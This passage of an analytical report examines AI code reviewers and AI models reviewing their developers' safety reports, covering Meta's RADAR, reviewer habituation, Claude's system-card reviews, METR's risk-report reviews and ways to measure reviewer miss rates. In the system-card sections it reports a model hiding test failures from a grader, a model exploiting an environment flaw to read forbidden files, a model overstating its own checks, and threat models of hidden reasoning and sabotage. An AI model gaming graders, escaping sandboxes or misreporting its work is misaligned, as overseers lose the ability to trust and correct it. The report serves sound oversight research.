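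The study also found that bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall as developers used more AI (2.6-fold versus 1.8-fold), which is a reason for caution. The extra fixes may have repaired old bugs that nobody previously had time for, or new ones that reviewers missed. He and colleagues looked for a sign of missed bugs and didn't find one. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. That test can't detect bugs that took longer to appear or that someone else fixed.

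### Meta's automatic approvals

The best field evidence for letting AI approval count comes from Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. RADAR-reviewed changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents (failures in live services) a fiftieth as often.

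An AI reviewer is only one part of RADAR. The system first excludes certain code, including anything that falls under US financial-reporting law. A separate model then scores how likely each remaining change is to cause an incident. By default, only the lowest-risk 5% of changes written by people qualify, but the lowest-risk half can qualify for some automated sources with a good record. Next, a language model reads the code. The change passes only if the model classifies every part as a safe kind of change, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Changes written by bots then wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them.

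Much of the difference in incidents may therefore come from choosing safe changes. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause only 40% of the incidents, so their incident rate would be about one-thirteenth that of the flagged changes before any reviewer had looked at either group. RADAR's success shows that the whole procedure can work on selected changes, but not how many defects the language model catches.

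The published rates also cover every change RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it didn't merge, so they don't isolate the changes with a clean verdict. Meta later relaxed one risk limit from the safest quarter of changes to the safest half. Adams and colleagues, who work at Meta, saw no sign of harm, but they report only overall rates, not rates before and after Meta relaxed the limit.

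An organisation most needs to know whether a person would have caught the defects that RADAR let through. Adams and colleagues appear to say, in an ambiguously worded footnote, that experts examined all the incidents and found none that a human reviewer would have detected. But the footnote doesn't explain how the experts decided this, and incidents are only the most visible kind of defect.

### Do people become less careful with AI-written code?

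The case for replacing human approval is stronger if people approve AI-written code without much thought. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents in public projects during 2025.

These reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The rise was smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths.

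Yu and colleagues checked whether reviewers had simply been getting easier or better work. The median size of the pull requests hardly changed. They also modelled each reviewer's approvals using both the date and the number of reviews the person had already done. If the agents' code had steadily improved, approval should have risen with the date, but it was more closely related to the reviewer's experience. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

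The agents may still have earned more trust. A change can get much better while staying the same length. Each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. The comparison with human-written code would also look the same if only the agents had improved, and all of them received updates in 2025. The people instructing the agents may also have become better at it.

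Yu and colleagues think habituation is more likely, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. But reviewers who find fewer problems will also approve more often and comment less. The study has no independent measure of how many defects the approved code contained, which would be needed to decide between the two explanations.

By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human review of agent-written code in public projects had become more common. More than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review, but by early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people. The two results are compatible, since people could be reviewing more of the agents' changes while reading each one less carefully. Agarwal and colleagues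 also warn that independent review can look more or less common for agents' work than for human work, depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer or an author.

### Pull requests that only an AI reviewed

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that had comments only from AI reviewers with those that had comments only from people. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests in the AI group, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 in the human group. They closed 34.9% of the AI group without merging, compared with 21.6% of the human group.

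Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI should assist human reviewers, not replace them, but the merge rates are poor evidence for this. The AI reviewers in the study could only comment, so somebody still had to decide whether to merge. A pull request without human comments may have been unwanted, regardless of what the AI wrote.

The study also classified AI comments by whether they contained words associated with important problems, such as crashes or security holes. In 60% of the 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that projects closed, fewer than a third of the comments contained such words. Without the same figure for merged pull requests, we can't tell whether poor comments contributed to the closures.

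More importantly for clean verdicts, the study includes only pull requests with at least one review comment, so it leaves out those where an AI reviewer found nothing and posted nothing. A low merge rate among changes that an AI criticized can't show whether the changes it cleared were safe.

### What developers worry about

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August. Most liked having an AI reviewer, and 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% said it had made them worse.

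Even so, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they relied on AI, and 54% found at least half the time that the AI's comments had missed important issues. The second figure can reflect only the misses that somebody later noticed.

Newman and colleagues list overreliance among the most severe problems with AI review, and it was the only one of these for which developers offered no helpful strategy. Developers could address inaccurate comments by running several AI reviewers or writing better instructions, and long-winded comments by asking for shorter ones. Some interviewees dealt with overreliance by avoiding AI review. The survey's strategies didn't include recording one's own judgement before seeing the AI's, which is the remedy with the best support in laboratory studies.

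AI review didn't seem to solve reviewers' shortage of time. People who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with pull requests than those who didn't, probably because the busiest reviewers had the most reason to try it. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

These answers measure worry, and a conscientious developer may worry without missing anything. Only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those with strong opinions may have been more willing to answer. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

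### Should an AI's approval count?

According to Newman and colleagues, the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Debian, which makes a widely used free operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, have guidelines that require human review of every pull request.

People who want AI approval to count argue that a required human approval is often a formality that delays the work and lets everyone believe a second person has checked it. Figures from He and colleagues support part of this argument, since about half of all pull requests at the company had only silent human approval. Anthropic's test of auto mode also supports part of it, since the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did. Meta's experience suggests that an organisation can drop human review of carefully selected changes without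 a visible rise in serious failures.

Nobody has compared how many defects a company's usual human approvers and an AI reviewer miss on the same routine pull requests, so this side of the argument lacks direct evidence. Counting approvals without comments can't replace that comparison, because some reviewers who leave no comments still read the code carefully.

Those who want AI approval to remain advisory argue that human approval is the last check that doesn't depend on a language model. This matters most when related models write and review the code. In the benchmark CRBugBench, even the best AI reviewer missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, which is some evidence that human review adds something. Several of Newman's interviewees also didn't want to automate review fully because they keep up with the product by reading other people's changes.

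Keeping AI reviewers advisory leaves human approval in place, but supporters of this approach have no evidence that requiring approval makes people look carefully. At the company He and colleagues studied, human review had become thinner while AI reviewers were still mostly advisory. A person in a hurry can also act on Copilot's advisory assessment with a single click.

The evidence justifies counting AI approval for narrow classes of change that are easy to undo and have a good record, as long as the author of the change can't rewrite the reviewer's instructions. It doesn't justify a general switch from human to AI approval. For riskier code, requiring both approvals makes sense only if the human reviewer has time to read the change.

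A company could get better evidence by giving experienced engineers a random sample of the changes its AI reviewer had approved, without telling them the verdict. If the engineers found serious defects in 1 of 500 changes, human approval would be adding little for that kind of change. If they found them in 25 of 500, the company would have a good reason to keep a human reviewer and give that person enough time. None of the field studies has run this test.

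## AI models that review their developers' safety reports

A misleading safety report can go unnoticed indefinitely, whereas faulty code that an AI reviewer approves may eventually fail and expose the mistake. So when Anthropic asks one of its models whether part of a system card is fair, the model's verdict is closer to an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts than to a code review. As with an audit, we can ask what the reviewer examined, which criteria it applied, what evidence it saw, how independent it was and what form its conclusion took.

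The review of the Opus 4.7 card in April 2026 was not a one-off. Anthropic has also included a section called "Claude's review of this assessment" in its cards for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. (A Fable and a Mythos with the same number are one model with different safeguards.)

### What Anthropic asks the reviewer

The Opus 4.8 card includes the full request that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it wanted the alignment section to be a broadly accurate summary of its internal investigations. It asked the model to compare the draft with internal discussions and judge whether the draft contained "material misrepresentations", left out important concerns that staff had, or fell short in some other important way. Mythos Preview could read many of the company's Slack channels, including the vast majority of the discussion of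 this assessment, and could send other AI agents to look into particular points.

The reviewer therefore assessed a draft of one section, mainly by whether it agreed with what Anthropic's staff were writing to each other. Readers can see the question but not the discussions, so they can't repeat the comparison. The reviewer would have no way to notice if the card omitted a concern that nobody at Anthropic had, or that staff raised only in conversation.

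The request also restricts what the reviewer may publish. Anthropic asked for a short opinion that would not reveal commercially sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing the model or make poorly supported claims. It also said it did not want to publish anything false or importantly misleading. These limits are reasonable, but they mean the reviewer wrote its public summary knowing it might have to leave things out.

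### What the reviewers found

| System card | Reviewer | Overall finding | Main reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview | A fair summary | Time pressure, open questions about how the model behaves when it suspects a test, thin evidence from internal use |
| Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Broadly accurate and candid | No test for one important behaviour, two related findings not clearly connected, one claim to confirm on the released version |
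| Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Honest and often self-critical | Two gaps, including how the model behaves when it directs other agents |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Accurate and unusually candid | Two incidents covered only in aggregate, one borderline result left out, an incomplete list of blind spots |

In the Opus 4.7 review, Mythos Preview wrote that the card disclosed the concerns that had received the most attention inside Anthropic. One was that Opus 4.7 became more deceptive when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test, and by more than recent models did. Natural20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* also quotes the reviewer as saying that staff had assembled the assessment "under real time pressure" and that evidence from internal use was "thinner than for some prior releases". According to All Things How, the reviewer added that some questions about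 the test-recognition results remained open. Anthropic broadly agreed.

These reservations are about the investigation more than the summary, since a card can accurately describe a rushed investigation. An auditor would have to decide whether the thin evidence was a scope limitation serious enough to qualify the conclusion. Mythos Preview mentioned the thin evidence but left its overall finding clean, so the reader has to guess how much that weakness matters.

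The Opus 4.8 review identified a weakness in one of the card's reassuring claims. Anthropic had found that in about one training episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 speculated about what would satisfy a grader, even where this differed from what the task required. In one case outside training, an AI grader that saw only the end of the model's work log kept telling it to continue because tests were failing. Opus 4.8 stopped writing the word "failed" and produced enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view. Anthropic called such cases very rare and concluded that the speculation had not led to more unwanted behaviour overall.

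Mythos Preview pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, in which a model behaves well during training in order to score well. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements. However, the card's list of key findings gives the reassuring conclusion without this caveat, which appears only in the review.

The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains the review most like an auditor's report. Mythos 5 named the kinds of internal record it had used, such as incident reports and training readouts. It wrote that the figures it spot-checked matched the underlying data, and that it was a different model from the ones being assessed. It also stated that none of its reservations amounted to a material misrepresentation, a judgement its Opus 5 review had not made clear.

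Those reservations concerned what Anthropic had chosen to include. The card described one incident in which the model got out of a test environment, but staff had discussed it alongside two other observations that the card covered only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed a third party's approval to describe them and considered neither as concerning as that incident. The need for approval is a legitimate constraint, but readers now know that the two observations exist and must take the company's word, and its model's, that they matter little.

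Anthropic's other replies are less convincing. Mythos 5 had noted that the card's list of blind spots omitted the thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic answered that no feasible number of tests could characterise such behaviours well, so this was an inherent limitation rather than a temporary blind spot. A reader worried about rare disasters needs to know about a permanent gap at least as much as a temporary one. Anthropic also said it had left out the borderline test result because the result was within the range of random noise. But according to Mythos 5, product changes had since addressed the issue, which suggests that somebody took it seriously.

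### How much evidence stands behind the reviews

The reviewer's access to internal discussions is a strength, because an outsider reading a system card can't easily tell what the company left out. Mythos 5 found the two incidents by comparing the draft with internal messages, so it did more than check whether the draft sounded candid.

An auditor keeps a file of the work, but Anthropic publishes only the conclusion. The September review gives neither the number of figures Mythos 5 spot-checked nor how it selected them. This matters because Anthropic has documented cases in which the same model overstated its own checking. According to the June card, Mythos 5 once reported a software release as healthy without verifying it sufficiently, and another time claimed to have tested work from end to end when it had not. These are selected examples from ordinary engineering work and don't show that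 its review was careless, but they are a good reason to publish a log of its checks.

Anthropic also found that when Mythos Preview first reviewed the Opus 4.8 card, it came across information about its Opus 4.7 review and produced a very similar one. Anthropic then told it to avoid discussions of earlier reviews and identified places where it might run into them. The company deserves credit for disclosing this, since readers could easily have mistaken the first result for a second independent endorsement. Anthropic therefore ran the review at least twice. It had a good reason, but readers deciding how much weight to give a favourable opinion would want to know how many runs there were and whether their conclusions differed.

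The review is also limited because the reviewer reads a near-final draft. Anthropic may improve the text in response or change it for other reasons, and the published opinion doesn't show which reservations still apply to the final version.

Nobody has published a miss rate for this task. Anthropic could estimate one by planting faults in draft cards, such as an omitted concern or an overstated result, and counting how many the reviewer misses. Without such a test, readers can't tell whether all four overall findings in the table are favourable because the cards were fair or because the reviewer rarely objects.

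### A fair report and a safe model

If a review correctly finds that a card is fair, readers can believe that Anthropic reported what it knew, but they can't conclude that the model is safe. That conclusion also requires that Anthropic's staff interpreted the evidence correctly and that their tests could have exposed a dangerous tendency if the model had one.

In July, Mythos 5 called the Opus 5 section honest, and Anthropic assessed alignment risk as very low. By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low because newly disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. It acknowledged that external evaluators had caught these incidents and its internal evaluations had missed them.

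The July review could still have been correct. Mythos 5 compared the draft with internal discussions, which would not have mentioned an incident that nobody at Anthropic yet knew about. The escape from the test environment in the September card is a similar case. An outside partner noticed that, in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 had used a flaw in the environment to read files it should not have had access to. The partner then searched its records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing earlier. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity, partly because neither model tried to hide its actions. Until the partner searched, comparing the Fable 5 card with Anthropic's internal messages could not have revealed the earlier escape.

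Claude's reviews examine the card's alignment section, but not the company's verdict on alignment risk, which appears in an earlier part on the risks that Anthropic's scaling policy covers. For Opus 4.7, thezvi quoted the verdict as saying that the risk was very low but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Someone who hears that "Claude reviewed the safety report" could easily assume that the review endorsed this verdict.

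The June card shows that an error can remain outside the reviewed section. Its executive summary described alignment risk as "low" instead of "very low", the rating in the body of the card. Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25, 16 days after publication. The error was minor and made the model look riskier than the company believed, but it was in the sentence most readers would look for first.

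Outside organisations can also review a report without judging the model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google. The research centre says it set out to assess transparency, verifiability and reporting practices, not the models themselves. A similar sentence above each of Claude's reviews would remove much of the ambiguity.

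### Reviewers from the same family

Claude models help to produce the evidence in the card as well as review the finished version. For the Opus 4.8 assessment, tools based on Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated how concerning each summary was. Researchers read some of those summaries and transcripts, staff wrote the card, and Mythos Preview compared it with the internal discussions. If Opus 4.7 had failed to recognise a kind of bad behaviour, staff might never have discussed it, and Mythos Preview would then have had no discussion of it to compare with the card.

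*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that most of the evaluators come from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Evidence that language models make correlated errors supports this objection, although nobody has measured how strongly errors correlate on this task. The paper claims only that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

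Anthropic has tested for a related bias by checking whether its models grade a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. A summary by hugobowne, in *Section 4b*, reports that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. Anthropic disclosed in the September card that Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to grade slightly more leniently when told the work was Claude's. Mythos 5, which reviewed that card, therefore did not show this leniency.

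These results are good evidence against simple favouritism in the two models that reviewed the cards, but they don't resolve the objection about shared assumptions. Two models trained on similar data by the same company could overlook the same problem whether or not anyone told them who wrote the transcript. The test also measures how models grade transcripts, whereas a system card is a company's account of its own product, so a reviewer that is strict with Claude might still accept Anthropic's reasoning too readily.

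Using another developer's model as the reviewer would address part of this problem, but Anthropic would have to give a competitor's model access to its internal messages. Human reviewers from an outside organisation would be more practical.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which are arguments about whether the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe. METR's staff ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which is a different question from whether the report matches internal discussions.

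The 2025 review covered a report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was low, but disputed one of Anthropic's arguments, that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR said the report was imprecise about which tasks counted, and that the model could in theory reason harmfully in an "instinctual" way that the evaluations would not reveal. METR considered such reasoning unlikely, but the possibility slightly reduced its confidence in the report's conclusion.

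For the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR broke the argument into separate claims and rated each one in three ways. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) includes these ratings:

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | Reasoning | Information provided | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk of a catastrophe from its misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
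| The alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |

A "significant issue" is one that creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without changing the report's main conclusion.

The second claim is a clean verdict, and the third concerns the miss rate behind it. METR agreed that Anthropic's assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but it was unsure whether the assessment would have found such goals if the model had been hiding them. This was partly because Opus 4.6 might recognise a test and behave differently in it, and partly because METR knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had not caught. A single statement that METR agreed with the alignment findings would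 have concealed this doubt.

METR saw less of Anthropic's internal discussion than Claude did, but it could ask questions. It received an unredacted report, a draft of an internal Anthropic review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment on how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a hidden task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable of this than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the report's other experiments. A reviewer who only checked whether each figure matched the internal record might have missed this reason to doubt the other experiments.

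METR is more independent than a model that Anthropic trained, but it still relies on the company for non-public evidence and can't easily discover what it hasn't received. It handled revisions more openly than Anthropic does with Claude's reviews. METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, published both reviews with an explanation of the differences, and recommended the review of the original version to readers.

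METR's agreement about Opus 4.6 also depended partly on events after the model's release. METR wrote in its March 2026 summary that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of ability. METR was right to use this evidence, but it is limited. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for failure-free running time in software, someone with no earlier opinion who had seen six quiet weeks should put the chance of another quiet year at only about 10%. METR did have many other reasons for confidence. Quiet weeks are also weaker evidence if incidents can go unnoticed, as Fable 5's use of the flawed test environment did. And a company can't use evidence from after a model's release to decide whether to release it.

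### Agreeing with a conclusion without accepting its support

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

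Much of the problem was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR criticised its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited earlier research showing that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. Separately, METR objected that the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly accelerating research before being able to automate it fully.

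METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. Its own evaluations after the model's release indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't carry out research and development in key fields, and there were no public reports of it automating R&D in any of them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, updated to take account of Anthropic's planned changes, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

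Criticising the support for a conclusion is useful even when everyone accepts the conclusion, because companies reuse their methods on later models, for which the conclusion may be false. Suppose a staff survey gives a reassuring result 98% of the time when a model can't automate research, and 90% of the time when it can. If the chance that the model had this ability was 1% before the survey, a reassuring result lowers it to 0.9%. An outside reviewer could rightly agree that the chance is very low, although the survey contributed almost nothing to that conclusion. If a later model has a 30% chance of having the ability, the same result lowers it only to 28%.

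If the reviewer reported only its agreement in the first case, the survey would look reliable, and the company might then trust it in the second. If the reviewer also said that the survey was inadequate, it would warn the company to find a better test before the answer became uncertain.

Claude's reviews could adopt METR's format. Mythos Preview's review of the Opus 4.8 card put its most important point about missing evidence in the middle of a paragraph that began by calling the section accurate and candid. In METR's format, the claim that speculation about graders had caused no extra bad behaviour would have had its own row. That row could have recorded that Anthropic reported its results accurately, that it ran no tests specifically for training-gaming, and whether the reviewer believed the claim anyway.

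## Ways to state the remaining risk

METR's claim-by-claim ratings suit a long report, but a programmer who receives dozens of verdicts a day needs something shorter. Designers of an AI reviewer's output can choose from six kinds of statement, and a good verdict will usually combine several.

| Statement | Data it needs | What a reader can infer | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped negative ("no serious security bug found in version 12") | A record of what the reviewer examined and looked for | The reviewer found nothing of that kind in that version | It is just as true after a poor search |
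| Miss rate, with its interval and test population | Cases with known defects | How often the reviewer passes defects like those | Real defects may be harder to find, and the reader still needs the base rate |
| False omission rate | A random sample of cleared items that people re-examine | How often similar cleared items are defective | The incoming work changes, or the people miss defects too |
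| Graded level | A written procedure for each level | Which reviews were more thorough | Readers treat the levels as equivalent |
| "Unable to conclude" | A rule for recognising missing evidence | Nothing about whether the item is sound | The reviewer doesn't notice what it lacks, or gives this answer too often |
| Expiry condition | Version records for the work and the reviewer | Whether the verdict still applies | Someone changes the reviewer without recording it |

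Scope and expiry take almost no effort to report, because the software already has a record of which version it read and which model and instructions it used. Neither shows how likely a defect is.

Graded levels have the same weakness unless someone measures how many bugs each level misses. A company might call a reading of the changed lines level 1 and a reading of the whole project level 2, and customers would assume that level 2 is much safer. If the company also published that level 1 misses 50% of bugs and level 2 misses 45%, customers could see that the extra work achieves little.

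Readers should treat an item marked "unable to conclude" as unreviewed. A developer could require this output whenever the reviewer can't open a file that the change depends on. Anthropic's auto-mode classifier can't give this output because it can only allow or block.

### Planting known defects

A team can measure a reviewer's miss rate by planting known bugs in sound changes, mixing those changes with ordinary work, and counting how many of the bugs the reviewer misses. Someone must keep a list of the planted bugs and remove them before merging the code. If the reviewer misses 20 of 100, its estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 13% to 29%.

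The result depends heavily on which bugs the team plants. Reintroducing bugs that once reached customers makes the test more realistic than planting bugs a model invents. Reporting the miss rate for each type of bug also helps. If the reviewer misses 10 of the 20 memory bugs and 10 of the other 80 bugs, its miss rate is 50% for memory bugs and 12.5% for the rest, a difference hidden by the overall rate of 20%.

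Planted bugs are especially useful after an update to the reviewer, because rerunning the same 100 cases takes little human work. But developers who keep adjusting a reviewer until it passes a fixed test may improve it only on that test, so the team should regularly replace some of the cases.

### Re-examining a sample of cleared items

Someone holding a clean verdict would rather know the false omission rate. A team can estimate it by having people recheck a random sample of cleared items. Suppose engineers recheck 200 changes that the reviewer cleared last quarter and find serious bugs in 3. The estimated rate is 1.5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 4.3%, calculated by the same method as for Anthropic's classifier.

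It is best to report the count and the interval together ("3 of 200, so probably between 0.3% and 4.3%"), because "1.5%" alone sounds more precise than it is. Leaving the number out would not make the reader's own guess any more precise. The figure is an average over cleared changes, not the chance that one particular change has a bug.

The engineers will also miss some bugs. The team can estimate how many by planting bugs in the sample. If the engineers find 12 of 20 planted bugs, they catch about 60%, so the 3 real bugs they found suggest the sample had about 5. The estimate then rises to 2.5%, with a wider interval because the 60% is uncertain.

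The interval is also too narrow if the sampled items aren't independent. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied AI judges that decide whether an agent completed its task. Several attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. One of their collections had 520 attempts at 13 tasks, but because of this correlation it held about as much information as 30 independent attempts. The number by which to divide the sample size is

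1 + (average group size − 1) × correlation within groups

If the 200 cleared changes came in groups of five from the same project, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, we would divide the sample size by 3. That would leave the equivalent of about 67 independent changes, and the interval would run from nearly zero to about 8%.

The time rechecking takes is a more serious objection. At half an hour each, 200 rechecks take 100 hours. That is little for a company whose reviewer clears 50,000 changes a quarter, but it could be more than a small team spends on all its review. Finding 12 bugs in 800 changes would give the same 1.5% estimate with a narrower interval, from 0.8% to 2.6%, but would take 400 hours. A small team could rely on a published miss rate from similar code, as long as it says that it didn't measure the figure itself.

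The team can also use the sample to estimate the miss rate for natural bugs. Suppose the reviewer cleared 9,000 changes and flagged 1,000, of which 500 had real bugs. A false omission rate of 1.5% implies about 135 missed bugs, or 21% of the total of 635. Because the 1.5% is estimated from a sample, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 5% to 44%. If the same reviewer missed only 2% of planted bugs, the team would have good reason to think the planted bugs were too easy to find.

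### Rare but serious defects

A random sample mostly finds common problems. Suppose one cleared change in 5,000 would wipe a customer database. A sample of 200 has only a 4% chance of including such a change.

A rare defect may account for nearly all of the expected harm. If 1.5% of cleared changes have an ordinary bug that takes two hours to fix, ordinary bugs add an average of 0.03 hours of work per cleared change. If 0.02% have a defect that wipes the database and creates 20,000 hours of work, that defect adds an average of 4 hours per cleared change.

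Finding no very damaging bugs in 200 changes is weak reassurance. By the rule of three, their true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which is 75 times the rate in this example. The verdict should therefore state that the sample is too small to estimate their rate.

A team can learn more by sampling dangerous kinds of change more heavily. It might recheck 100 payment changes and 100 others, even if payment changes are only 5% of what the reviewer clears. If the engineers find bugs in 4 of the payment changes and 1 of the others, the team should report 4% and 1% separately. Weighting those rates by how common each kind of change is gives an overall rate of 1.15%, rather than the 2.5% from pooling the two samples.

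Planting also works for grave defects, since the team doesn't have to wait for one to occur naturally. This measures how often the reviewer misses them but not how often they arise. If the possible damage is great enough, a team may reasonably decide that no sample of practical size justifies skipping human review.

### Checking a reviewer's stated confidence

An AI reviewer could also estimate the risk itself, for example by reporting that a change is 99% likely to be sound. A reviewer is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the changes are sound, so about 90% of the changes it rates 90% likely to be sound should be sound.

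To check this, a team can group past verdicts by stated probability and have people re-examine a random sample from each group. The results might look like this:

| Stated chance that the change is sound | Changes rechecked | Sound | Actual share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 200 | 192 | 96% |
| 90% | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| 70% | 50 | 36 | 72% |

A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the stated and actual figures, weighted by the number of cases. Here it is about 3.4 percentage points, which seems good even though the reviewer understates the risk in the top group, the one that matters most for clean verdicts. In that group, 4% of the changes have defects, four times the 1% the reviewer stated.

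Language models have mostly been overconfident as judges. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one that was subtly wrong. When the models stated their own confidence, GPT-4o chose correctly 49.7% of the time, about chance, with a calibration error of 39 points. The most accurate model, Qwen3-235B, chose correctly 77.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 12 points. Asking GPT-4o ten times and using the share of matching answers as its confidence raised its calibration error to 47 points.

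All of those models are now old, and some later ones do better, at least on ordinary questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer (0.105). Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, so a team can't assume that a newer reviewer is better calibrated.

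Teams can compare an overconfident reviewer's past scores with the outcomes and correct its stated confidence, for example from 99% to 96%. A correction made for one kind of work may not suit another. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested 1,176 transfers between tasks, such as from mathematics questions to code. One standard correction borrowed from another task did harm 34% of the time, compared with 9% for a simpler correction based on 16 labelled cases from the new task. Most of the reviewers they tested were small models, so corrections may transfer better for stronger ones.

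Afrin and Shihab also built a statistical test that can show a borrowed correction is unsuitable. Even with 1,024 labelled cases, the test had only a 13% chance of detecting a bad correction, so passing it doesn't show that the correction works.

Confidence based on outside checks may be more reliable than the confidence a model states. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), a separate program checked the claims in a model's answer and used the share that passed as a trust score. On 958 answers, this score was still overconfident, but its calibration error was 9.3 points, compared with 13.9 for the models' stated confidence. A code reviewer might similarly base its confidence on the number of specific checks it ran that passed.

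### Clearing only what stays under a risk limit

A team could let the reviewer clear only changes it is very confident about and send the rest to people. The team would still have to choose a confidence threshold, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) points out that a threshold set by hand gives no formal guarantee about the error rate among accepted verdicts.

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing the threshold so that the average risk stays below a limit. It doesn't require the reviewer's confidence to be calibrated. The team collects cases with known outcomes, has the reviewer score them, and counts how many defective cases each threshold would clear. It then picks the loosest threshold for which

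(defective cases cleared + 1) / (total cases + 1) ≤ risk limit

With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, the threshold may clear up to 9 defective cases. The added 1 allows for the next case also being defective and getting through. The theorem in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) also covers losses of different sizes, so a team could count a wiped database as 100 times worse than a minor bug. The team would then have to replace the added 1 with 100 and would need far more test cases to meet the same limit.

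In this form, the method limits the joint probability that an item is defective and gets cleared, not the false omission rate. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, adapted the method to limit the error rate among accepted verdicts. Their rule requires

risk limit × verdicts accepted − wrong verdicts accepted ≥ 1

If 500 verdicts pass the threshold and the limit is 1%, at most 4 of them may be wrong. If no threshold satisfies the rule, the reviewer abstains on everything. A team that cares about missed bugs should apply the rule to clean verdicts alone, because accurate complaints could otherwise offset wrong clean verdicts in the combined error rate.

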